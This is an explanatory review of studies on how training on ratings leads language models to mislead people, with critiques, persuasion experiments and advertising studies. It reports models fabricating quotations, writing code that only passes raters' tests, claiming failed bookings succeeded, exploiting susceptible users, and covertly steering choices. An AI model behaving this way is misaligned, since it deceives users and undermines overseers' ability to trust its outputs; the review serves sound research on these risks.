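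Christiano's suggestion also assumes that the defender is as capable as the attacker and has the same information. The manager may have no second assistant, or one that can't open the sales folder. Arai and Ren's results also suggest that a model that is good at producing hints may not be good at spotting them. If developers train the defender on approval too, it may learn that managers dislike being told they have been misled.

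## Experiments that trained models on ratings

A model can earn approval by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. Algebra can't determine which is easier to achieve through training, so several groups of researchers have trained models to find out. People judged the answers in some experiments, and a second language model took their place in others.

### Wen and colleagues' test with human raters

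Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF leads to unintended sophistry, in which a model becomes better at convincing raters of wrong answers without its developers intending it. Earlier researchers had mostly made models misleading on purpose, for example by instructing them to deceive.

They needed tasks with answers they could check without relying on raters, and chose two:

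- **Reading.** The model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or a little under 4,000 words. It chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then wrote an argument for its choice. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had already established the right answers.
- **Programming.** The model wrote Python programs to solve difficult puzzles. A program was correct if it passed all of the dataset's tests for that puzzle, of which there were 34 on average.

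Wen and colleagues used small models, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. They first trained the models to imitate good examples, then used reinforcement learning with three rewards. For reading, they tried a task-specific reward model, trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and a general one, trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers to their own prompts.

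Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they built a substitute. In a pilot study, raters had mostly judged a program by writing two or three simple tests for it. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. People's verdicts correlated with true correctness at only 0.49.

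Wen and colleagues then had people judge the models' answers to 250 questions for each dataset. For reading, 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. For programming, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers had hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, but dropped the careless ones after a practice round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. The raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

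| Before and after reinforcement learning | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming, two simple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | little change | −1.8 points | little change |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

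Approval rose in all three setups without a matching improvement in correctness. With the general reward model, the approval formula implies that wrong answers account for about 9.3 points of the 9.4-point rise in approval. With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up doing worse than chance. Their errors rose much more than approval did, which implies that they also rejected more of the correct answers.

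Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning, probably about 100 in each setup. The comparison is fair because raters saw wrong answers to the same questions both times. But questions that a model gets wrong twice are probably harder than average, so the rise of 23.5 points is more informative than the 70.2 per cent, which doesn't measure how often people would accept a wrong answer in general.

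The raters do not seem to have put less effort into checking the trained model's work. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on it (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71 to 90 per cent of raters, depending on the setup, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. The evidence is weakest for programming, where there were only ten raters and the rise was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

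The researchers also trained models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the larger rise in the earlier experiments.

### How the trained models misled people

Asked a reading question about redirecting money to open-access journals, the model wrongly answered that publishers would end up with more funds, both before and after reinforcement learning. Before the training, it offered a loose argument about subscriptions and fees. Afterwards, it presented what looked like quotations from the passage, with named economists and a figure of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. A rater agreed with the answer, citing the statistics. Wen and colleagues classify this evidence as fabricated.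 Even if it had been genuine, a gain for the whole economy would be weak evidence about publishers' funds, so the figures worked rather like the irrelevant neuroscience in Weisberg's experiments.

The model also fabricated evidence before reinforcement learning, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. Its earlier arguments also sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, which raters noticed. The later arguments were more consistent, and their faulty claims about cause and effect were harder to spot. Sometimes the model quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. This is closer to the hint about Dana, because a rater who looked up the quotation would find it.

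The programs misled people differently. Before reinforcement learning, a wrong program typically failed the first test a rater wrote. Afterwards, a wrong program could pass all three to five of a rater's tests. In one example, the later program passed 26.8 per cent of the dataset's tests and the earlier one passed 58.3 per cent, but only the later one passed every test the rater tried. The later programs were also harder to read. Their logic was more tangled and they were less often divided into small named parts, so raters gave up following the code and relied on their tests.

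Wen and colleagues also tried to catch wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its output. Other researchers had built a similar probe for "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. That probe scored 99.3 per cent on a measure where guessing scores 50. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing on the model trained with simple tests, even after they tuned it.

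A sleeper agent has learned two ways of behaving, and the probe may be detecting the switch between them. A model that has only learned to write programs that pass simple tests may have no such switch. If nothing inside the model distinguishes correct programs from ones that merely look correct, even a better probe could not tell them apart.

### The passage that the reward models never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on this study. When they ran its code, they noticed that the trained reading model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. They looked for the reason and found two serious problems, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

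First, neither reading reward model was given the passage. Each scored an argument using only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. Second, the model being trained was given only the opening of each passage, cut to under 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to determine the answer. By that check, about 89 per cent of the training passages and about 86 per cent of the validation passages did not.

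The model therefore had little chance of learning to give correct answers, and the reward model could not have distinguished them from wrong ones anyway. Almost the only way to raise the reward was to write arguments that sounded better, so the experiment could hardly have shown whether training favours persuasion over accuracy.

Chandna and colleagues reran the setup with the general reward model. When they used the original code, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full passage to both models. Llama 2 cannot take in texts that long, so they replaced it with Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards, and wrote prompts that distinguished verified from unverified quotations. This time the reward rose and accuracy increased to about 70 per cent.

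To see which change mattered, they restored the missing and shortened passages but kept the newer model and prompts. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, which shows how much the passages matter. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern also depended on the older model or prompts.

The reruns by Chandna and colleagues were also limited, because they covered only one of the three setups and involved no human raters. They looked for accuracy falling while the reward rose, but in the original study accuracy had fallen by only 1.8 points, and the important change was in what people believed. A model whose accuracy stays near chance could still be getting more convincing, but nobody tested this by showing its answers to people.

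### The reply, and what survives

Wen and colleagues replied that they had intended the reward models to be flawed, but not the trained models to deceive people. They had not prompted for deception, trained on examples of it or explicitly rewarded it. They left out the passage because real raters don't have time to check a long document for every answer, and earlier experiments had also kept passages from judges. They added that common training software often shortens texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones.

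The point about raters is fair, since someone who clicks thumbs up without opening the sales folder is in much the same position as that reward model. But Chandna and colleagues answer that the judges in the earlier experiments had other help, such as verified quotations or an opponent arguing the other side. They also complain that the paper never mentions these choices. That seems right about the shortened passages, but an appendix does list what the reward models received, and the passage isn't on the list.

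The shortening is also harder to defend as realistic. It is like training the sales assistant to answer questions about a folder while letting it read only the first page. A company might do this by accident, but would have good reason to fix the mistake, since it wants an assistant that can answer the questions.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the measurements of people, and the critique gives no reason to doubt the verdicts that raters reported or the rise in the false positive rate. A model trained with a reward model that never checks the facts can learn to write arguments that mislead careful people, even when they have the passage in front of them. The reading experiments don't show that this happens when the model and the reward model can both see the evidence, and the rerun suggests that it may not.

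The programming result is more reliable. The reward there did contain information about correctness, since a program that fails the simplest tests is certainly wrong. Chandna and colleagues found that roughly a third of the puzzle descriptions were cut off and that programs were limited to 384 tokens, which might have pushed the model towards dense code for reasons unrelated to raters. They did not rerun the programming experiment, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if those problems explained most of the effect.

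The reward in the programming experiment came from two tests that imitated raters, not from a model trained on ratings. The part of the study that did train on human ratings has the worst flaws. Together, the experiments are good evidence that optimising for a shallow check can produce work that people also fail to check properly, but weak evidence about how often normal RLHF does this.

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk. They point out that training on users' feedback has already caused such problems in deployed systems, most obviously with the overly flattering GPT-4o update in 2025.

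### Choosing the replies that change people's minds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) rewarded persuasion directly in a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss political issues with AI systems instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

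Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, a language model drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model selected the one with the largest predicted effect. The model that writes the drafts never changes, so this isn't reinforcement learning. Both the training data and the final results came from real people.

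Choosing replies this way moved opinions by a further 2.3 points for open models with only basic conversational training. It raised the effect of the small Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. The average gain was only 0.6 points for commercial models that their developers had already trained extensively, possibly because each model's drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

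The selected replies contained more factual claims, and slightly fewer of them were accurate. For the open models, selection added about one checkable claim per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Other changes that made the systems more persuasive had similar effects:

- Instructing a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. With that instruction, 62 per cent of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.
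- The March 2025 version moved opinions 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 points lower. The two versions are thought to be the same size, so OpenAI's later training probably made the difference.

Across the eight persuasion strategies the researchers tried, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but with only eight strategies the estimate was very uncertain (0.05 to 0.99).

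The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of making so many claims. With the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and selection, a conversation contained about 22 checkable claims, nearly 30 per cent of them inaccurate. The averages across the study were 5.6 claims and 16 per cent. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

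These systems persuaded people with explicit statements, most of them true, that anyone could in principle have looked up. That doesn't look much like innuendo or empty prose. But 22 claims in nine minutes is about one every 25 seconds, and nobody can check claims at that rate. The experiment doesn't show whether people weighed the evidence or just took its quantity as a sign of a strong case.

Every system was instructed to persuade, so the persuasion was intended. But the study shows that accuracy can fall when developers select replies for their effect on people, even if no one selects for falsehood. The same might happen when developers select for approval, if readers also approve of answers packed with facts, but the study did not measure approval.

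### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Micah Carroll, one of the critics of the reading experiments, had earlier helped to lead a study of what happens when developers train models on a different kind of rating, users' thumbs up and thumbs down (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). Another language model simulated the users, because exposing real people to advice about drugs or violence would have been hard to justify.

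They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of the situations. In each round they collected conversations, trained the model towards the ones that the simulated users had liked most and away from the ones they had liked least, and then repeated the process with the updated model. The conversations were of four kinds:

- Users of a therapy chatbot wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked replies that supported them. The model learned to encourage them.
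- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users were unsure about doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- Users asked about politics in a way that revealed their views. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the views were.

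In the booking conversations, the model sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The question persuades by hint, without stating anything false or revealing the reason for it. This behavior emerged because users who gave up on the trip had no failed booking to complain about.

In the first version of the therapy experiment, every user rewarded encouragement, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore ran another version in which only 2 per cent did. The model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

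Some simple algebra shows why so small a minority is enough. Let g be the share of susceptible users, a the gain in rating when the model encourages one of them, and b the loss when it encourages anyone else. If the model has to treat everyone alike, encouragement pays only when

g × a > (1 − g) × b.

With g at 2 per cent, a model that can't tell the two groups apart makes a net gain from encouragement only if a is more than 49 times b. But a model that can tell them apart can encourage only the susceptible users, so it gains g × a and loses nothing, however small g is. In the experiment, the model could identify these users from background notes that described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that other cues worked as well.

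Targeting also largely hides the problem from developers who look only at average behaviour. After training in which 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model scored the same as before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because nothing in those tests resembled the users it had learned to treat differently.

Paid raters are harder to target in this way because a model usually has no information about who will score its answer. It can exploit weaknesses that most raters share, but not the gullibility of a particular rater.

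The obvious remedies worked poorly. Drawing up to three-quarters of the training data from safety datasets did not much reduce the harmful behaviour, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking conversations, though, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from them, which would be harder to detect.

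Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to have these weaknesses. Their results show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such weaknesses, but not how many real people would thank a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. They accept that the feedback in the smoking conversations was unrealistic, but argue that a small minority of such users would be enough for a model to learn this behaviour. That argument is persuasive as long as a model used by real people could identify those users as easily as this one could.

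Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) later found, in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, that the effect varies a lot between models and situations. They adapted three of the four kinds of conversation and trained 11 open models, all fairly old and small, again with simulated users, half of whom were susceptible. In the therapy conversations, larger models exploited susceptible users less than smaller ones did (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84). In the advice and politics conversations, larger models exploited them more than smaller ones did (0.81 and 0.72).

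Eshuijs and colleagues traced the difference to features of the situation, such as whether the prompt cast the model as a therapist and whether the model had to infer who was susceptible. They also used a training method that mostly reinforces what a model already tends to produce for a given prompt. The earlier method selected the most extreme conversations from a large batch, so a rare harmful reply was more likely to influence training. A model's existing tendency to behave well may therefore protect users more under some training methods than others.

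### Persuading a listener that is also a model

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a model to persuade by choosing what to reveal. They drew on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. It describes how an informed sender can influence a perfectly rational receiver who knows exactly what the sender is doing.

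Take the vendor whose assistant pushes price cuts. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a price cut would pay off, and the manager will make the cut if the chance seems to be at least 50 per cent. If the assistant revealed everything it knew, the manager would cut prices 30 per cent of the time. Instead, suppose the vendor designs it to recommend a cut whenever one would pay off, and also in three out of seven cases when one would not. When the manager sees a recommendation, the chance that the cut will pay off is

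0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5.

That is just enough to persuade the manager, who cuts prices every time the assistant recommends it, which is 60 per cent of the time. Half of those cuts lose money. The manager reasons correctly and knows how the assistant works, but the vendor has still doubled the number of price cuts by making the assistant less informative.

Cheng and You trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to change another language model's position on a controversial claim, and rewarded it according to how far that position moved on a seven-point scale. Over three rounds of conversation, the average shift rose from 0.21 points before training to 0.38 after it. A single message produced almost no shift before or after training. Training also improved the model's results against two other language models that were not used in training, so what it learned was not specific to one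 listener.

The 45 people in the study only read transcripts and judged whether the listener's reactions were plausible, and nobody tried to persuade them. The listeners also differed too much to all be good stand-ins for people. Before any training, the same small model moved one listener by 1.34 points over three rounds and another by 0.21.

### A judge that sees everything and is still fooled

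The reading experiments were flawed because the model couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that avoided both problems. A model about as strong as Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained on hard mathematics questions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge. It read each question and the full solution, and the reward was the share of its votes that accepted the solution. The judge could answer about two-thirds of the questions correctly on its own.

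Accuracy on questions held back from training peaked at about 73 per cent and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also became less correlated with whether the solutions were right. So the model first learned to solve more problems and then learned to get wrong solutions accepted, even though correct solutions were possible and still earned a reward.

That weakens one reassuring reading of Chandna and colleagues' rerun, that a model will learn to be right as long as it and its judge can see the evidence. Their rerun might have stopped before the decline began, or their reward model might have been harder to fool. Developers usually rely on a judge because they lack the correct answers that let Kenton and colleagues see the peak, so they could also find it hard to know when to stop.

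Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy by about two points. The critic needed a strict word limit, because without one it learned to win nearly every time by writing at length, even when the solution was correct.

### Where people took part

These studies differ in who supplied the reward and who judged the result.

| Study | Source of the reward | Judge of the result |
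|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading | Reward models trained on human ratings, without the passage | People |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | Two simple tests that imitated raters | People |
| Chandna and colleagues | Reward model trained on human ratings, with the passage | Known answers |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Prediction of how far people would change their minds | People |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Mostly language models |
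| Eshuijs and colleagues | Simulated users | A language model, checked against three people |
| Cheng and You | Simulated listener | Simulated listeners |
| Kenton and colleagues | Weaker language model | Known answers |

Nobody seems to have repeated the part of Wen and colleagues' study that used human participants with a current model and the missing passages restored. The two 2026 studies in the table used simulated users or an AI judge.

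The simulated results apply to people only to the extent that people and models are misled by the same things. The reading experiments showed some overlap, since arguments that a reward model scored highly also misled raters who had the passage. But that reward model was trained on human ratings, so it could have learned human weaknesses. A general-purpose model used as a judge may have different weaknesses, and a person given three minutes and a 4,000-word passage might miss an error that even the weakest of these judges would catch.

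## Experiments on what readers believe and notice

The raters in Wen and colleagues' study knew their job was to judge answers, yet they accepted more wrong ones after the model was trained with RLHF. Most people who use an assistant are trying to do something else, such as choose a product or form an opinion on a policy. Several experiments since 2024 have put people in that position and recorded what they believed or chose. Some also asked participants whether they had noticed anyone trying to influence them.

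Such experiments can show whether an answer changed a reader's belief, whether it worsened their judgement, and whether they noticed its influence. Suppose the manager reads the hint about Dana. Their belief has changed if they now think she is more likely to be at fault. Their judgement has worsened if this belief fits the evidence less well than the one they would have formed from a neutral answer. They have not noticed the influence if they don't realise that the answer made them more inclined to blame Dana.

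The checkable answer would also shift the manager's belief from the website to the price rise, but it would improve their judgement. A manager could see that a jealous colleague wanted Dana blamed and still become suspicious of her.

### False explanations

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a false verdict misleads people more when it comes with an explanation. The main results come from 589 people in the United States, who each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system gave a verdict on the headline, and the person could revise the rating. One group saw only the verdicts, and another also saw explanations. Some of the verdicts in both groups were wrong.

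GPT-3, an old OpenAI model, wrote the explanations. The researchers checked them and kept 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. The two kinds did not differ significantly in length, reading level, sentiment or subjectivity, so deceptive explanations had no obvious advantage in style.

A wrong verdict from the AI with no explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Because the researchers knew which headlines were true, these results show that people's judgement got worse as well as that their beliefs changed. Most of the effect came from the verdict alone, though, so people were deferring to the AI even when it gave them no reasons to evaluate.

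The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that deceptive explanations change beliefs more than honest ones do. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, deceptive explanations changed ratings by 0.40 points more than honest ones for true headlines and by 0.29 points more for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations may benefit from novelty and emotional content, as false news seems to. A simpler possibility is that ratings had more room to move in the deceptive direction. Someone who correctly rates a true headline at 4 can raise the rating by only one point after an honest explanation, but can lower it by three after a deceptive one.

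The researchers also separated explanations that were logically valid, meaning that they would support the verdict if their claims were true, from invalid ones that only seemed to support it. Here are two false explanations of the fall in sales:

- Valid: "The website caused it, because every lost order was one that a customer had abandoned at the new checkout page."
- Invalid: "The website caused it, because it went live in January and cost twice its budget."

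Participants found invalid explanations less credible and were misled less by them, so they did some reasoning about what they read. But a reader who checks only the logic would accept the explanation about the checkout page, because its error is factual. The paper recommends teaching people to spot invalid arguments, although the experiment didn't test any teaching.

People who did better on a three-question test of resisting tempting wrong answers were not significantly harder to deceive, though such a short test could have missed a modest benefit. People who trusted AI more were misled more by wrong verdicts given without explanations, but trust did not significantly change the extra effect of adding explanations. The researchers measured trust after the task, so some people may have reported trusting the AI because they had just gone along with it. The follow-up questions, which covered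 reasoning and trust, did not show whether people had noticed the deception.

An explanation can also mislead when nobody designed it to. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect how sure the model was, people's confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Misplaced confidence can also lead people to skip worthwhile checks.

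### Assistants with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 233 people, some of whom were given an assistant that was secretly working against them. Half of the scenarios were about shopping, such as choosing a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, and half were about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend or criticism at work.

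Each scenario had four options, one best and three harmful. In the shopping scenarios, the harmful options were a product with the marks of a scam, an over-budget product that did more than the buyer needed, and a product with a low initial price that committed the buyer to a subscription. In the emotional scenarios, the harmful options were to avoid the problem, to vent without trying to solve anything, and to blame oneself. Participants rated all four options, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

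The researchers assigned each person to one of three assistants, all based on GPT-4o. The first was neutral and tried to help. The second was manipulative, with a hidden aim of steering the person towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
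| Shopping: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different shopping figures for the first two assistants, 35.8 and 62.3 per cent. With those figures, the effect of the hidden aim would be about 27 points instead of about 33, which is still large. The researchers had designed some options to be worse for the person, so a shift towards those options meant that judgement got worse here too. More than a quarter of shopping decisions moved to a harmful option even after people talked to the neutral assistant.

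Adding the list of tactics did not significantly change how often people switched to harmful options. Apparently, a capable model given an incentive to manipulate people could do so without being told how. Training on ratings can create such an incentive even if nobody writes down a method.

Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the emotional scenarios, 86.4 per cent found the assistant with only a hidden aim helpful, compared with 87.1 per cent for the neutral one, so a developer could not have told from those two figures that one assistant was doing harm. In the shopping scenarios, 97.5 per cent found the neutral assistant helpful, compared with 86.8 per cent for the one with only a hidden aim and 78.9 per cent for the one that also used tactics, so the ratings there were a weak sign of harm.

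Sabour and colleagues conclude that people were largely unaware of the manipulation, but the evidence is indirect because they never asked participants whether they suspected a hidden motive. Some participants mentioned one in their written comments. In the shopping scenarios, 13.2 per cent of those who used the assistant with a hidden aim did so, as did 28.9 per cent of those who used the one that also had tactics, and nobody who used the neutral one. With 233 people in six groups, those percentages amount to roughly five and eleven people. Others may have been suspicious but not written it down.

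The decisions were also hypothetical. Participants acted on behalf of an imaginary person with set needs and budget, chose among invented products without brand names, and had no money at risk. Someone spending their own money might look up reviews and discover that a product didn't exist. The assistants also had each participant's personality test results.

### Advertisements inside answers

A more ordinary reason for companies to give an assistant a hidden aim is that advertisers will pay for it. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its replies, choosing products to suit the topic and what it had inferred about the user. They told 179 people that the study was about the chatbot's personality and had them use it for tasks like planning meals and drafting a cover letter. Each person used a version with no advertisements,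 one with unlabelled advertisements, or one with a small "Sponsored" link below each reply that contained an advertisement. Each version ran on either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, which made six groups of about 30 people.

Tang and colleagues found that people who used GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements rated it as more credible and helpful than did people who used it without advertisements. They report this advantage only for GPT-4o. One reason seems to be that participants mistook links to advertised products for references. One said the chatbot "seemed to pull information from credible sources". Very few participants clicked on any link, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that readers will reward answers that give checkable evidence.

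Tang and colleagues ran standard tests on a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, and found that it performed slightly worse with the advertising instructions. Its score fell from 64.6 to 62.2 per cent on a test of general knowledge and from 30.8 to 28.2 per cent on a programming test, and changed little on four others. On another test, in which a language model graded the replies, the advertising version scored lower in every category. These tests don't measure how well participants did their tasks, and participants and the AI grader saw replies from different models, so the results are weak evidence that people preferred worse answers.

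Participants usually noticed the products without recognising them as advertising. In the four groups shown advertisements, between 67 and 88 per cent noticed products or brands. One participant who noticed Coursera and LinkedIn assumed that the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and hardly anyone clicked it. More people asked the chatbot about the advertising or told it to stop. One asked whether anyone was paying it to advertise, and felt lied to when it denied this.

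After participants had given their ratings, the researchers asked them about advertising in chatbots, and many called it manipulative or intrusive. But an assistant trained on the earlier ratings would learn to keep the advertisements and leave off the labels.

The study provides less evidence on how the advertisements changed people's beliefs and choices. Users of GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements reported more positive views of the products, but the result comes from about 15 people, and the researchers did not measure purchases. The clearest harm is in one participant's cover letter for a teaching job, where the chatbot wrote that the applicant had created classroom materials with Canva, a design tool it was advertising. An applicant who missed that sentence would have sent an employer a claim about themselves that an advertiser had prompted.

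### Steering readers towards sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a much larger experiment at Princeton University. The researchers had 2,012 regular e-book readers each choose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495, a fifth of which they had randomly designated as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the rest, and someone who ignored sponsorship would pick one about 20 per cent of the time.

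Participants used either an ordinary search page or one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the simplest chat version, the assistant listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In three other versions, it tried to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.

| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
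| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from search to chat made no significant difference by itself, but adding persuasion to the chat raised the result by 34 points. The five models did not differ significantly. The warning and labels reduced the effect by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

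The detection scores reflect both whether participants noticed bias and how accurately they identified the favoured books. After choosing, participants said whether they had perceived any bias, and those who had were asked which books the system had favoured. The score is the average share of those books that were sponsored, with a zero for everyone who reported no bias. Most participants reported none, but those who did usually named sponsored books. With open persuasion, 22.3 per cent reported bias, and about 80 per cent of the books they named were sponsored. With concealed persuasion, the figures were 14.6 per cent and about 68 per cent.

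A zero doesn't always mean that someone missed the persuasion. Participants who had read a warning and seen labels still averaged only 35.1 per cent. Some of them presumably knew the books were sponsored but didn't consider open advertising bias. Salvi and colleagues offer a related explanation, that people noticed the label but didn't connect it to the assistant's arguments.

Concealment also made the assistant less effective for the advertiser. An assistant that hid its aim raised the share of sponsored choices by 14 points over neutral chat, about 40 per cent of the increase an unrestrained one achieved. To stay hidden, it had to promote the sponsored books less, for example by writing shorter descriptions of them.

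The averages only partly support the conclusion that the people who were persuaded were the ones who didn't notice. With unrestrained persuasion, 61.2 per cent chose a sponsored book and 22.3 per cent reported bias, so at least 38.9 per cent chose one and reported no bias. Judging by the neutral chat, up to 26.8 per cent would have chosen one anyway. The assistant therefore persuaded at least 12 per cent of participants who reported no bias, and the true figure is probably well above that. For concealed persuasion, the same calculation gives no minimum above zero, because the 14.6 per cent who reported bias could in principle include everyone whose choice had changed. That would be surprising, but ruling it out would take results for individual people.

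The assistants rarely lied outright. They described sponsored books more warmly and used 67 more words on average. They also added caveats to the other books much more often, or described them so flatly that nobody had a reason to choose them. These last two tactics, which made the alternatives look worse, were the most strongly associated with people choosing sponsored books. They resemble the hint about Dana, since a reader who checked each sentence might find nothing false. But the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so we can't tell from the study whether the caveats caused the choices. People who were already losing interest in a book might have prompted the assistant to add caveats.

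It is less clear whether anyone's judgement got worse. Sponsorship was unrelated to whether a book suited the reader, so diverting about a third of choices should have led some people away from books they would have liked more. To see how much people valued their choice, Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 to give it up. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant differences between groups, and the researchers take this as a sign of genuine conviction. But most people in every group took the dollar, even though the books cost $7.40 on average, so they may not have cared much which book they got.

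After the researchers revealed the persuasion, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups and by an insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. Some people evidently thought less of their choice once they knew how they had been persuaded. People who used a chat assistant had also been more satisfied with the experience than people who searched, but no more confident that the book would suit them. The assistant would therefore have scored higher on satisfaction for reasons unrelated to the book.

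### Debate champions, canvassers and AI

Persuasive AI doesn't have to work by stealth. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison between people and AI systems, used systems instructed to persuade mainly by providing information. It includes four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on a British policy from 0 to 100, talked for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI system arguing for it, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

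The human persuaders included members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
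| Tournament winners | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | About 13 points |

Debaters in the coaching practised against the AI, reviewed which of their conversations had worked and saw what the AI would have written instead. The coaching did not make them significantly more persuasive.

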